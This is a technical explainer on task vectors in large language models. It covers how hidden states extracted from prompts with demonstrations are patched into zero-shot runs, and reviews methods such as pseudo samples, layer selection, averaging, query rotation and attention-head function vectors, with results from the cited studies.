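# Task vectors in large language models: extracting a task representation from demonstrations and injecting it into hidden states

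## Background: what happens inside a model that reads examples

A task vector is a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, that can replace the worked examples in a language model's prompt. Researchers obtain one by running the model on a prompt with examples and copying part of its internal state. When they insert that state into a second run, on a prompt without examples, the model often still performs the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gave the idea its name, using models that are now old. Its running example is the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a language model completes with "Yellow".

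The prompt contains two demonstrations and a query. A demonstration is an input paired with its correct output, such as "Apple → Red". The query, here "Corn", is the input whose output the model must predict. The model makes this prediction at the arrow after the query, which is called the reasoning token. Other prompts use a colon or another separator in place of the arrow. The term "reasoning token" is unrelated to the written reasoning of "reasoning models".

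The model can name colours from the demonstrations alone, without any change to its weights (the numbers fixed in training). This ability is called in-context learning, or ICL. The term became common with GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave it 10 to 100 demonstrations.

A zero-shot prompt contains a query, such as "Corn →", but no demonstrations. Brown and colleagues also included a written instruction in their zero-shot prompts, but research on task vectors usually omits it. Without an instruction, the prompt doesn't specify whether the answer should be a colour, a plural or a Spanish translation. Demonstrations show which task is intended, and they can improve accuracy substantially. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi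 and Sohn (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on eight text-classification benchmarks was 63.5% zero-shot and 82.7% with 30 demonstrations.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens. The colour prompt has ten tokens if every word, comma and arrow counts as one. Real tokenizers can split a single word into several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, uses four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*).

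The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or an "activation" in many papers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 12,288 numbers, so a ten-token prompt produces 960 hidden states. The simplest task vector is a copy of one hidden state.

Layers revise a hidden state by adding to it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update for layer l in a form equivalent to

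hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of the layer's attention heads and mₗ the output of its feed-forward block, which works on the hidden state after the heads have added their part. Unrolled from the bottom, the hidden state at any layer is the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), whose *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* made this way of looking at transformers standard, point out that what one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer actively cancels it. This is why outside intervention is feasible at all. Adding a foreign vector to a hidden state is the same kind of operation that every layer performs; overwriting the hidden state is more drastic, because it also discards what the earlier layers had built up there.

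Attention heads move information between tokens. For every token, a head multiplies the hidden state by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value vectors. (The query vector is unrelated to the query of the prompt.) To update the hidden state at the final arrow, the head compares the arrow's query vector q with the key vector kⱼ of each token j, and gives that token a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ / √n), where n is the number of entries in the key vector. The weights sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix to bring it back to the size of a hidden state, and adds the result to the hidden state at the arrow. A layer has many heads, which run in parallel, and their outputs are added together, so a researcher can isolate the contribution of a single head. Some methods for building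 task vectors use this property.

Feed-forward blocks (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) work on one token at a time, so they can't carry information from "Red" to the final arrow. Each block expands the hidden state to a larger number of units, typically about four times as many, applies a simple nonlinear function and projects the result back down. This transforms what is already at a position. Barez and colleagues credit these blocks with much of a model's factual recall, so they are a likely place for the model to recover the fact that corn is yellow. Newer models have changed both attention and feed-forward blocks. Llama 3 uses a variant of attention and a gated feed-forward block, and DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of many feed-forward "experts". These models still use the running sum, which matters more to work on task vectors than the details of either component.

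Each position can draw information only from itself and earlier positions. The first arrow in the colour prompt follows only "Apple", so no hidden state there can reflect the rule. The final arrow follows the rest of the prompt, so it is the natural place to look for a summary of the task, and there is some direct evidence that one forms there. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied the small model Gemma-2 2B and traced a flow of information that accounts for at least 90% of its ICL performance. In this flow, task information forms at the individual demonstrations, with later ones also drawing on earlier ones, and attention heads then gather it at the last separator.

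Finally the model has to produce a word. It multiplies the last layer's hidden state at the final arrow by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives each token u a score zᵤ. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(u) = exp(zᵤ) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

If the model answers correctly, "Yellow" gets the highest score. Applying this final scoring step to a hidden state from an intermediate layer, a technique called the logit lens, gives a rough reading of what that state contains.

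Because of the model's architecture, whatever the demonstrations contribute to the answer must reach a single vector, the final-layer hidden state at the last arrow. A hidden state from a middle layer may not hold the whole rule yet, because attention heads in later layers can still read from "Apple", "Red" and the other demonstration tokens. Activation patching can test whether the middle-layer state already holds the rule.

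### Copying a hidden state to see what it causes

Activation patching means saving a hidden state (or some other internal quantity) from one run and writing it into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". They run the first prompt and save the hidden state at "Tower" in layer 20. Then they run the second prompt, overwrite a hidden state at the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The model now answers "Paris", even though the logit lens ranks "France" first for the saved state and "Paris" only third. Patching measures a state's effect on the output, which can differ from what one can read from the state.

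In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions for copying a state between runs. Copying it from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if either of two components is enough to produce an output, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still produces it.

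The basic task-vector experiment is a patch that tests sufficiency. The experimenter copies the hidden state at the final arrow from a source run, whose prompt contains demonstrations, into a target run, whose prompt is only "Corn →". The source prompt normally ends with a stand-in query such as "Plum", called a pseudo sample, so that the vector doesn't depend on the real query. If the model now answers "Yellow", the copied state was enough to make it perform the task in that setting. I think this is good but limited evidence.

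A successful patch does not show that ordinary ICL depends on this one state, which would take the reverse experiment. It also does not show where the computation happens because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a state copied from layer 15 already reflects the processing in the layers below it. A patch also carries over every difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise choosing prompts that differ in one narrow respect, but a prompt with demonstrations differs from a bare query in many. The copied state may convey the rule, or it may convey only that the answer should be a colour or a single capitalised word. Either of those hints would raise accuracy somewhat without the model having the rule.

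### Why anyone wants a task vector

Part of the interest is scientific. A model could in principle do ICL in many ways. It could, for instance, compare each new query with the demonstrations and imitate the closest match, in which case there would be no compact "rule" to find. Hendel and colleagues proposed something simpler. Write S for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the model; their hypothesis is that

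T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The first stage, A, compresses the demonstrations into a vector without using the query, and the second stage, f, applies this vector to the query without using the demonstrations again. If a vector extracted with "Plum" as the query makes the model answer correctly for "Corn", the split is at least a workable approximation for that task.

A task vector also saves computation. The model processes demonstrations in the prompt again for every query, unless the operator caches the intermediate results, which takes up memory. In the colour prompt, the query and its arrow make up two of the ten tokens. A more realistic prompt in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) has four one-line demonstrations and a query, which come to 45 tokens for the Qwen models. The five lines are of similar length, so the query alone needs about nine. With a task vector, a thousand queries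 would take roughly 9,000 tokens instead of 45,000, not counting the one-time extraction of the vector.

Kwon and colleagues timed queries on Llama 3.1 8B. A query took 0.224 seconds with demonstrations, 0.022 seconds zero-shot and 0.024 seconds with a task vector of the kind Hendel and colleagues introduced. Extracting the vector took about 28 seconds, so on these figures it saves time overall after some 140 queries. But average accuracy was 63.5% zero-shot, 70.8% with the vector and 82.7% with demonstrations, so the vector provided only a little over a third of the accuracy gain that demonstrations did.

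### Similar names, similar aims

The term "task vector" has an earlier meaning that is still widely used. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) coined it in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* for the difference τ = θ_ft − θ_pre between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. Adding a multiple of τ to the original model improves its performance on the task, and subtracting one worsens it. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Such a vector has one entry for every weight it modifies, often billions, and computing it requires fine-tuning a model. Hendel and colleagues deliberately reused the term because their motivation was similar, but their vectors are in the space of hidden states and don't change the weights.

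Steering vectors are also in that space, and they are harder to distinguish from task vectors. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other and added the scaled difference during a new run, which made the output more affectionate. A similar vector for weddings raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. A common later method averages the difference over many contrasting pairs. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering belongs beside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. By that classification, adding a task vector is a form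 of steering. But a steering vector pushes output towards a topic, tone or attitude, and much the same push works for any input. The correct effect of a task vector depends on the query, because the vector has to make the model return "Yellow" for corn and "Red" for a tomato.

Like task vectors, soft prompts are meant to replace demonstrations with something shorter, but they are learned through training. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few artificial token vectors in front of the input and adjusted them by gradient descent on labelled data, keeping the model frozen. For the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, five such vectors contain 20,480 trainable numbers per task. At that model size, their method, which uses longer prompts by default, matched fine-tuning the whole model on a standard set of language-understanding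 tests. A soft prompt is added at the input layer and takes up extra positions that the model has to process with every query. The original task vector method injects its vector at an intermediate layer, at a position already in the prompt, and obtains it by running the model on the demonstrations, without training. Later methods also use gradient descent to find the vector they inject.

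## Extracting a vector with demonstrations and a pseudo sample

Hendel and colleagues extract the vector in one run of the model and inject it in a second run. The procedure for the colour task is as follows.

1. Join the demonstrations S to a pseudo sample x′ and a final arrow: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model on this prompt up to layer L.
3. Save the hidden state at the final arrow, the reasoning token. This is the task vector θ(S).
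4. Start a second run on the real query alone: "Corn →".
5. When this run reaches layer L, overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with θ(S).
6. Let the remaining layers run as usual and take the token they predict.

L can be any layer. One run on the demonstrations yields a candidate vector at every layer, so trying another L means repeating only steps 4 to 6. The arrow in step 4 is a placeholder that any other token could replace, because step 5 overwrites its hidden state and "Corn", which comes before it, can't attend to it. Above layer L, the arrow can still attend to "Corn", which is how the query influences the answer.

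The blog post *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs* gives a small example. Llama 2 continues "France ->" with "Italy". The blogger ran the model on "Egypt -> Cairo, Norway -> Oslo, Estonia ->", saved the state of the last token at layer 14 and patched it into the France prompt. The model then answered "Paris". It had answered "Tallinn" to the Estonia prompt, so the saved state conveyed the task of naming capitals without forcing the answer "Tallinn".

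### Two independence conditions

The procedure tests the claim that T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)). Hendel and colleagues take their framing from learning theory, where a hypothesis class is a set of functions that share one form and differ only in their parameters. Linear classifiers, for example, have the form h(x; θ) = θ·x, and a learning algorithm looks for the θ that best fits the training data. In ICL, on this view, the demonstrations are the training data, A is the learning algorithm and θ = A(S) is what it learns. The hypothesis class {f(·; θ)} is the set of functions the frozen model can compute with different injected vectors θ. For LLaMA 7B, θ has 4,096 entries.

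The equation holds only if A doesn't depend on the query and f doesn't depend directly on the demonstrations. An ordinary run doesn't guarantee either condition, because the final arrow comes last in the prompt and can attend to all the earlier tokens. It can attend to the query "Corn" while θ is being computed, and to the demonstration tokens "Apple" and "Red" afterward.

The pseudo sample meets the condition on A because "Corn" doesn't occur in the source prompt. The condition on f holds because the prompt in the zero-shot run has no demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues note that, apart from token positions, this procedure has the same effect as stopping the layers above L from attending to the demonstrations.

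They also tried to keep the query out of θ more directly by blocking attention to it, but this worked poorly. They give no reason, but an arrow with no readable input before it is probably unlike anything in the training data. A pseudo sample keeps the prompt normal and removes the vector's dependence on "Corn", although the vector may now depend on "Plum". Strictly speaking, the procedure computes θ(S, x′), and the equation holds only to the extent that the choice of x′ makes no difference.

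### Results on 18 tasks

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks: six manipulations of letters and lists (a → b), four translations between English and French or Spanish, four linguistic tasks (go → going) and four kinds of factual knowledge (France → Paris). Every answer was a single token. The models were LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B.

On average, the injected vector kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that a model reached with demonstrations. Without a vector or demonstrations, accuracy was only 10 to 20%. For LLaMA 7B, the individual results average out at 13% zero-shot, 76% with the vector and 84% with demonstrations. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as a few of the results show:

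| Task | Model | Zero-shot | Task vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | LLaMA 13B | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Next letter | GPT-J 6B | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| First item of a list | LLaMA 30B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Lowercase to uppercase | LLaMA 7B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Spanish to English | Pythia 2.8B | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| English to Spanish | Pythia 2.8B | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

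LLaMA 30B can name the first item of a list without any help, so its success with the vector doesn't show that the vector works. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a sensible standard, under which a task vector has formed successfully if it beats the zero-shot prompt and comes close to the accuracy of ICL. In Pythia 2.8B, translation from Spanish meets this standard, but translation into Spanish falls far short of ICL despite beating the zero-shot prompt.

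To test whether the later layers still rely on θ when they can also read demonstrations, which a zero-shot test can't show, Hendel and colleagues left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and injected the vector of another. With past-tense demonstrations (go → went) and no injection, the model formed the past tense with 96% accuracy. When they injected the vector for gerunds, it produced gerunds with 95% accuracy. Injecting the vector for the first item of a list over demonstrations of the last item gave 78% accuracy on the injected task, and injecting the vector for uppercase over demonstrations of the next letter gave 77%. The later layers thus mostly followed the state at the arrow, even though they could attend to demonstrations of a different task. This is better evidence than the zero-shot result that ordinary ICL relies on this state, but it covers only three pairs of simple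 tasks.

Hendel and colleagues also read θ with the logit lens. In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens for French-to-English translation include "English" and "translate", those for the previous letter include "alphabet" and "preceding", and those for capitals include "capital" and "cities". The prompts contain none of these descriptions. The lists are less striking for other models. For Pythia 12B, the tokens for French-to-English translation are mostly single letters and function words. For GPT-J, the tokens include possible answers to the task, such as "getting", "storing" and "working" for gerunds and "London", "Paris" and "Berlin" for capitals.

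The vector must convey more than what kind of word to produce, although GPT-J's lists are consistent with it conveying only that. With the vector, GPT-J named the correct capital 72% of the time, whereas a hint to name some city would rarely lead to the right one. A word that can be read from a vector also may not be part of what makes it work. In *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs*, Llama 2 had to reverse short number sequences, and the logit lens showed "reverse" among the top tokens in the attention output at layer 15. Subtracting that token's embedding didn't change the model's answer.

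Hendel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only simple tasks with one-token outputs, and harder tasks, such as arithmetic reasoning, may need more than one vector. They also don't explain how the model builds θ from the demonstrations or how the later layers use it.

### Choosing the layer

To find L, Hendel and colleagues measured accuracy with different layers on a development set, which is a set of labelled examples held back for such choices. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, and the number of that layer was similar in all the models. LLaMA 7B has 32 layers and LLaMA 30B has 60, so the peak comes relatively earlier in the larger model.

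Later measurements also peak near the middle of the network. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, found that average accuracy on six tasks rose up to layer 14 and then fell. Their default model was Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) measured how well the task could be decoded from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers. Decoding worked best at layer 15 for part-of-speech tagging and layer 13 for bitwise arithmetic. Because the best layer differs between tasks, some researchers choose it separately for each task, as in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024).

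Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, offer an explanation for the peak and a cheaper way to find it. They took 100 prompts for each of several tasks, normally with 15 demonstrations per prompt, and recorded the hidden state at the last separator in every layer. Write h̄ₜ for the average state of task t, and varₜ for the average squared distance of its states from h̄ₜ. For each layer they computed

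TDNV = Σₜ Σₜ′≠ₜ (varₜ + varₜ′) / (2‖h̄ₜ − h̄ₜ′‖²)

Task-distance normalized variance (TDNV) is low when the states of each task lie close together and far from those of other tasks. From the bottom layer to the top, TDNV fell and then rose in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder, and also in Mamba, which isn't a transformer. States from the layer with the lowest TDNV made the most accurate task vectors. One can therefore choose L from the source runs alone, without patching every layer and checking the answers. But computing TDNV requires several tasks.

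Jiang and colleagues also applied the model's final scoring step to the hidden state at each layer. This seldom gave the correct answer up to the best extraction layer. In later layers, its accuracy rose quickly while the accuracy of the task vectors fell. So the later layers replace a description of the task with the answer to one particular query, which during extraction is the pseudo sample. A late vector for the colour task would hold something close to "Purple". Li and colleagues similarly attribute the drop after layer 14 to noise from the labels that the model predicts for its dummy queries.

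### What the pseudo sample leaves behind

Even at the best layer, θ probably still contains some information about "Plum". The hidden state at the arrow is a running sum, and attention heads in the lower layers could have added information about the word just before the arrow.

Hendel and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence by extracting 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, with different demonstrations and a different pseudo sample each time. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks. A t-SNE plot, which reduces vectors to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible, showed a separate cluster for each task. They concluded that neither S nor x′ has much influence on θ. The influence is small compared with the distance between tasks, but the test doesn't measure accuracy, and two vectors from one cluster could still perform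 very differently.

Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that they do. The team repeated each experiment with five random seeds on Llama-2-7B, using ten demonstrations and one dummy query. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. The middle column shows results for a remedy they tested, which averages several vectors.

| Task | Task vector | Averaged vector | Demonstrations |
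|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 56.2 ± 2.8 | 61.0 ± 1.0 | 64.8 ± 4.8 |
| English to French | 63.2 ± 3.6 | 66.5 ± 2.2 | 74.3 ± 0.8 |
| Person to instrument | 61.8 ± 8.4 | 67.4 ± 2.6 | 71.7 ± 3.7 |
| Person to occupation | 27.9 ± 15.2 | 42.7 ± 4.2 | 56.1 ± 2.7 |
| Product to company | 55.5 ± 20.1 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 80.8 ± 0.8 |
| Landmark to country | 57.8 ± 26.3 | 81.0 ± 1.7 | 87.0 ± 0.3 |

For landmarks, accuracy with the task vector varied by 26 points, while accuracy with demonstrations in the prompt barely changed. The demonstrations evidently conveyed the task every time, and the variation came from compressing them into one state. Li and colleagues attribute it to both the demonstrations and the pseudo sample. Neither their experiment nor the 50 vectors of Hendel and colleagues can separate the two effects, because both vary the demonstrations and the pseudo sample together. A cleaner test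 would hold the demonstrations fixed and change only the pseudo sample.

Su, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Plain Demos*, call this problem "pseudo-sample overfitting". They try to detect Alzheimer's disease from transcripts in which all the speakers describe the same picture. The differences between patients and healthy people are therefore subtle, and a vector that reflects one arbitrary transcript could easily mislead the model. The worry is reasonable, but they assert the effect without measuring it. They also attribute the point to Hendel and colleagues, who had reported the opposite.

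Their own comparison would make such overfitting as bad as it can be, because they extract and inject the conventional task vectors at the last layer. If a vector replaces the final hidden state, no layer remains to combine it with the real query, so the model predicts the token it would have predicted for the pseudo sample. Poor results from that set-up are weak evidence against vectors from a middle layer.

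Kwon and colleagues offer a way to tell a good extraction from a bad one. They drew 30 demonstrations 20 times over for each of four classification benchmarks, and extracted vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by four methods, including that of Hendel and colleagues. For each draw they calculated

d = 𝔼ₓ[ D_KL( P_ICL(· | x, S) ‖ P_TV(· | x, θ) ) ]

Here P_ICL is the model's distribution over the possible labels given the demonstrations, and P_TV is its distribution with the vector. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P_TV is from P_ICL, and 𝔼ₓ averages over queries. Draws with a lower d gave higher accuracy, and most correlations between the two exceeded 0.6 in magnitude. Calculating d requires no labelled test data, so someone with unlabelled queries could extract several vectors, each from its own demonstrations and pseudo sample, and keep the one with the lowest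 d.

### More demonstrations and more prompts

Using more demonstrations makes the vector steadier. Jiang and colleagues split the state hᵢ(K), extracted from the i-th prompt with K demonstrations, into three parts:

hᵢ(K) = μ(∞) + [μ(K) − μ(∞)] + [hᵢ(K) − μ(K)]

μ(K) is the average state over many prompts with K demonstrations, and μ(∞), the value it would approach with unlimited demonstrations, is treated as the ideal task vector. The first bracket is the bias, an error shared by all prompts with too few demonstrations. With no demonstrations, the state reflects only the model's prior from pretraining. The second bracket is the deviation of one prompt's state from the average, including any effect specific to its pseudo sample.

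In their measurements, the size of the bias and the squared size of the deviation both shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of demonstrations, so going from 5 to 20 demonstrations would cut each to about a quarter. They also proved this rate for a single layer of simplified attention, where the attention weights add up to one and each further demonstration therefore takes weight away from the query. A real model has many layers and a running sum that preserves earlier contributions, so the proof makes the rate plausible for language models but doesn't establish it.

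In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, more demonstrations made the task easier to decode for both tagging and arithmetic, but by noticeably different amounts. Jiang and colleagues replaced some of the input–output pairs with wrong ones and found that ICL accuracy held up until about 40% of the pairs were wrong. Errors late in the prompt did more damage than early ones because fewer correct pairs followed to compensate. It is therefore safer to put examples with doubtful labels first.

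Averaging vectors over prompts reduces the deviation but not the bias. If the prompts are independent, the average of M vectors has an expected squared deviation M times smaller than that of a single vector. Jiang and colleagues found that the average consistently gave higher accuracy than individual vectors, even though it mixes states from different queries.

Averaging has since become the usual practice. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a task vector as typically the mean hidden state of the arrow tokens at a chosen layer over multiple prompts. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used 100 prompts with 60 examples each for extraction. Getting that many examples is easy when a program can generate them, as it could there for tasks like copying one of two operands, but much harder when the examples are, say, medical transcripts.

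Li and colleagues extract several task vectors from a single prompt. Each arrow after the first follows at least one complete demonstration and a new input, so that input can serve as the pseudo sample. In "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", the hidden state at the second arrow is a task vector from one demonstration, with "Lime" as the pseudo sample. They average the vectors from the last seven arrows of a prompt with ten demonstrations, leaving out the earlier arrows because too few demonstrations precede them.

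They store and replace the attention outputs at the arrow in the first L layers, not the hidden state itself. Without averaging, this is equivalent to the original method because the same attention outputs lead to the same hidden state at layer L. With averaging, mean accuracy over the six tasks in the table rose from 53.7% to 63.9%, while accuracy with demonstrations was 72.5%. The standard deviation fell in every task, and for landmarks it dropped from 26.3 to 1.7 points. In GPT-J, mean accuracy rose less, from 35.6% to 41.5%.

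For sets of up to 100 examples, they compared two ways of combining vectors. Simple averaging divides the examples into groups, extracts a vector from each group and takes the mean. The other method, which they call divide-and-conquer, uses one example from each group as the dummy query when extracting that group's vector. It then builds a new prompt with these dummy queries and their correct labels as demonstrations, and injects each group's vector at the arrow of its own example. The final vector is extracted from the end of this prompt. Both methods improved as the number of examples grew from 10 to 100. Divide-and-conquer was worse than simple averaging with few examples but better with many.

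### Query rotation

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demonstrations*, deal with the case where labelled examples are scarce. Their method, Dynamic Vector, starts with a step called exhaustive query rotation. From N labelled examples they build N prompts, and each example takes one turn as the query:

Pₙ = {(xₘ, yₘ) : m ≠ n} followed by xₙ

With three colour examples, the prompts would be "Lime → Green, Plum → Purple, Apple →", then "Apple → Red, Plum → Purple, Lime →", and then "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They run the model on each prompt, take an internal state oₙ at the last token and average:

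ō = (1/N) Σₙ oₙ

Every example is the pseudo sample once and a demonstration N − 1 times, so no single example can dominate as the query. Dynamic Vector takes oₙ from the combined output of the attention heads in each layer, then splits the average of the oₙ into segments and learns where to inject them. Rotating the pseudo sample works just as well with other kinds of vector.

Cai and colleagues added rotation to the plain task vector on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with eight labelled examples for each of six classification tasks. All six tasks improved, and the average rose from 22.5% to 28.7%. Rotation also raised the average for Dynamic Vector from 55.7% to 60.5%, though its effect varied more by task. News classification rose from 58.9% to 79.2%, but sarcasm detection fell from 58.7% to 50.4% and question classification from 34.3% to 25.4%.

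They also compared rotation with averaging over randomly shuffled prompts. On average over three tasks, the eight rotated prompts did better than 1, 50 or 100 random ones in all three models tested. It's hard to see why they should beat 100. If the shuffling uses the same eight examples, each is the query about a dozen times in 100 prompts, so the random prompts are already nearly balanced. The advantage may come from something other than balance, or it may be partly luck, since the effect varied so much between tasks.

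Even with rotation, the plain task vector scores far below ordinary ICL. On SST-2, which asks the model to label a film review as positive or negative, the vector scored 27.8% without rotation and 32.8% with it, while eight demonstrations in the prompt gave 93.1%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the model probably often produced words that weren't labels. Scores like these depend on how the experimenters treat invalid answers. Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so invalid answers can't lower the vector's score in their tests.

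## Building the vector from attention heads

A hidden state copied from the final arrow can carry traces of the pseudo sample along with the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first averaged the hidden state over many antonym prompts. Adding this average to GPT-J's hidden state as it processed a query without demonstrations gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. For a more selective source, they turned to attention heads, because information from the demonstrations can reach the final arrow only through them. They summed the average outputs of a few heads, chosen for their measured effect on the answer, and called the sum a function vector.

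### Scoring the heads

The method needs two kinds of prompt for each task. Correct prompts contain ordinary demonstrations. Shuffled prompts keep the same inputs but pair them with the wrong outputs, as in "Apple → Green, Lime → Purple, Plum → Red, Corn →". This shuffled prompt still shows the format and that the answers are colours, but not how to choose the colour. The correct and shuffled prompts therefore differ in far fewer ways than a prompt with demonstrations and a bare query do.

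We number the attention heads across the whole model and write aⱼ(p) for the vector that head j adds to the hidden state at the last token of prompt p.

1. Run the model on a set Pₜ of correct prompts for task t, and average the output of each head:

   āⱼ(t) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ_{p∈Pₜ} aⱼ(p)

2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt p̃ and record the probability of the right answer y.
3. Run it on p̃ again, replacing the output of head j with āⱼ(t). The gain in probability is the causal indirect effect (CIE) of that head:

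   CIE(j; p̃) = P(y | p̃, aⱼ := āⱼ(t)) − P(y | p̃)

4. Average the CIE over the set P̃ₜ of shuffled prompts for each task, and then over the set T of tasks. This gives the average indirect effect (AIE):

   AIE(j) = (1/|T|) Σ_{t∈T} (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σ_{p̃∈P̃ₜ} CIE(j; p̃)

5. Keep the set H of heads with the highest AIE and add up their average outputs:

   v(t) = Σ_{j∈H} āⱼ(t)

The word "indirect" comes from causal mediation analysis, where it refers to the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is a set of correct demonstrations and the intermediate variable is the output of one head.

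A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has three heads and hidden states of two numbers. On one shuffled colour prompt, the probability of "Yellow" is 0.20, and inserting the average output of head 1 raises it to 0.26. On a second shuffled prompt, the same replacement raises the probability of the right colour from 0.10 to 0.20. The CIEs are 0.06 and 0.10, so head 1 averages 0.08 on the colour task. Doing the same for the other heads, and for a second task of forming plurals, might give this:

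| Head | Mean CIE, colours | Mean CIE, plurals | AIE | Average output on colour prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | (0.5, −1.0) |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | (1.5, 0.2) |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | (3.0, 2.0) |

If H is limited to two heads, it contains heads 1 and 2, and the function vector for colours is (0.5, −1.0) + (1.5, 0.2) = (2.0, −0.8). H excludes head 3 because that head has no effect on the answer, even though its output is the largest. The function vector for plurals is the sum of the same two heads' average outputs on plural prompts.

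For each task, Todd and colleagues computed the averages from 100 correct prompts and the scores from 25 shuffled prompts, each with ten demonstrations. They scored all 448 heads in GPT-J on 18 tasks, which takes about 200,000 patched runs. That is much more computation than the single run Hendel and colleagues use, but it identifies heads that can be used for every task.

They kept ten heads in GPT-J because the gain from adding more began to level off at that number for most tasks. For larger models they increased the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads: 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and in GPT-NeoX, and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The strongest heads are mostly in the middle layers. At the final token, GPT-J's top ten attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, which would be "Red" and "Green" in the colour prompt.

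GPT-J normally adds each head's output to the hidden state at that head's own layer. Todd and colleagues instead add the whole sum at layer 9, about a third of the way up the model, even though the top ten heads include some in layers 8, 12 and 24. They justify this on the grounds that nearby layers share a common space because they all add to the same running sum. As a check, they also added each head's average output at its own layer. On most of the six tasks tested, this worked about as well as the single vector, though it was worse for translation into French and better for the past tense.

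### Results and the filter behind them

The six tasks were antonyms, word capitalisation, country capitals, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, without and with the function vector.

| Model | Shuffled, without | Shuffled, with | Zero-shot, without | Zero-shot, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
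| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

On 34 further tasks, GPT-J's average accuracy with the vector was 80.4% on shuffled prompts and 46.1% zero-shot. Llama 2 70B averaged 93.0% and 74.2%. Accuracy again varied widely between tasks. In GPT-J's zero-shot results, the vector for capitals reached 83.2% and the one for the past tense only 19.7%. For synonyms, sentiment, athletes' sports and lowercasing a first letter, the vector had little effect in GPT-J.

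In every model, the vector did better on shuffled prompts than on bare queries, probably because shuffled prompts already supply the format and the kind of answer, so the vector only has to add the rule. The selection of heads may also contribute. A head that conveys only the format adds little on a shuffled prompt, so it gets a low score and is left out of the vector, even though a bare query needs that format information.

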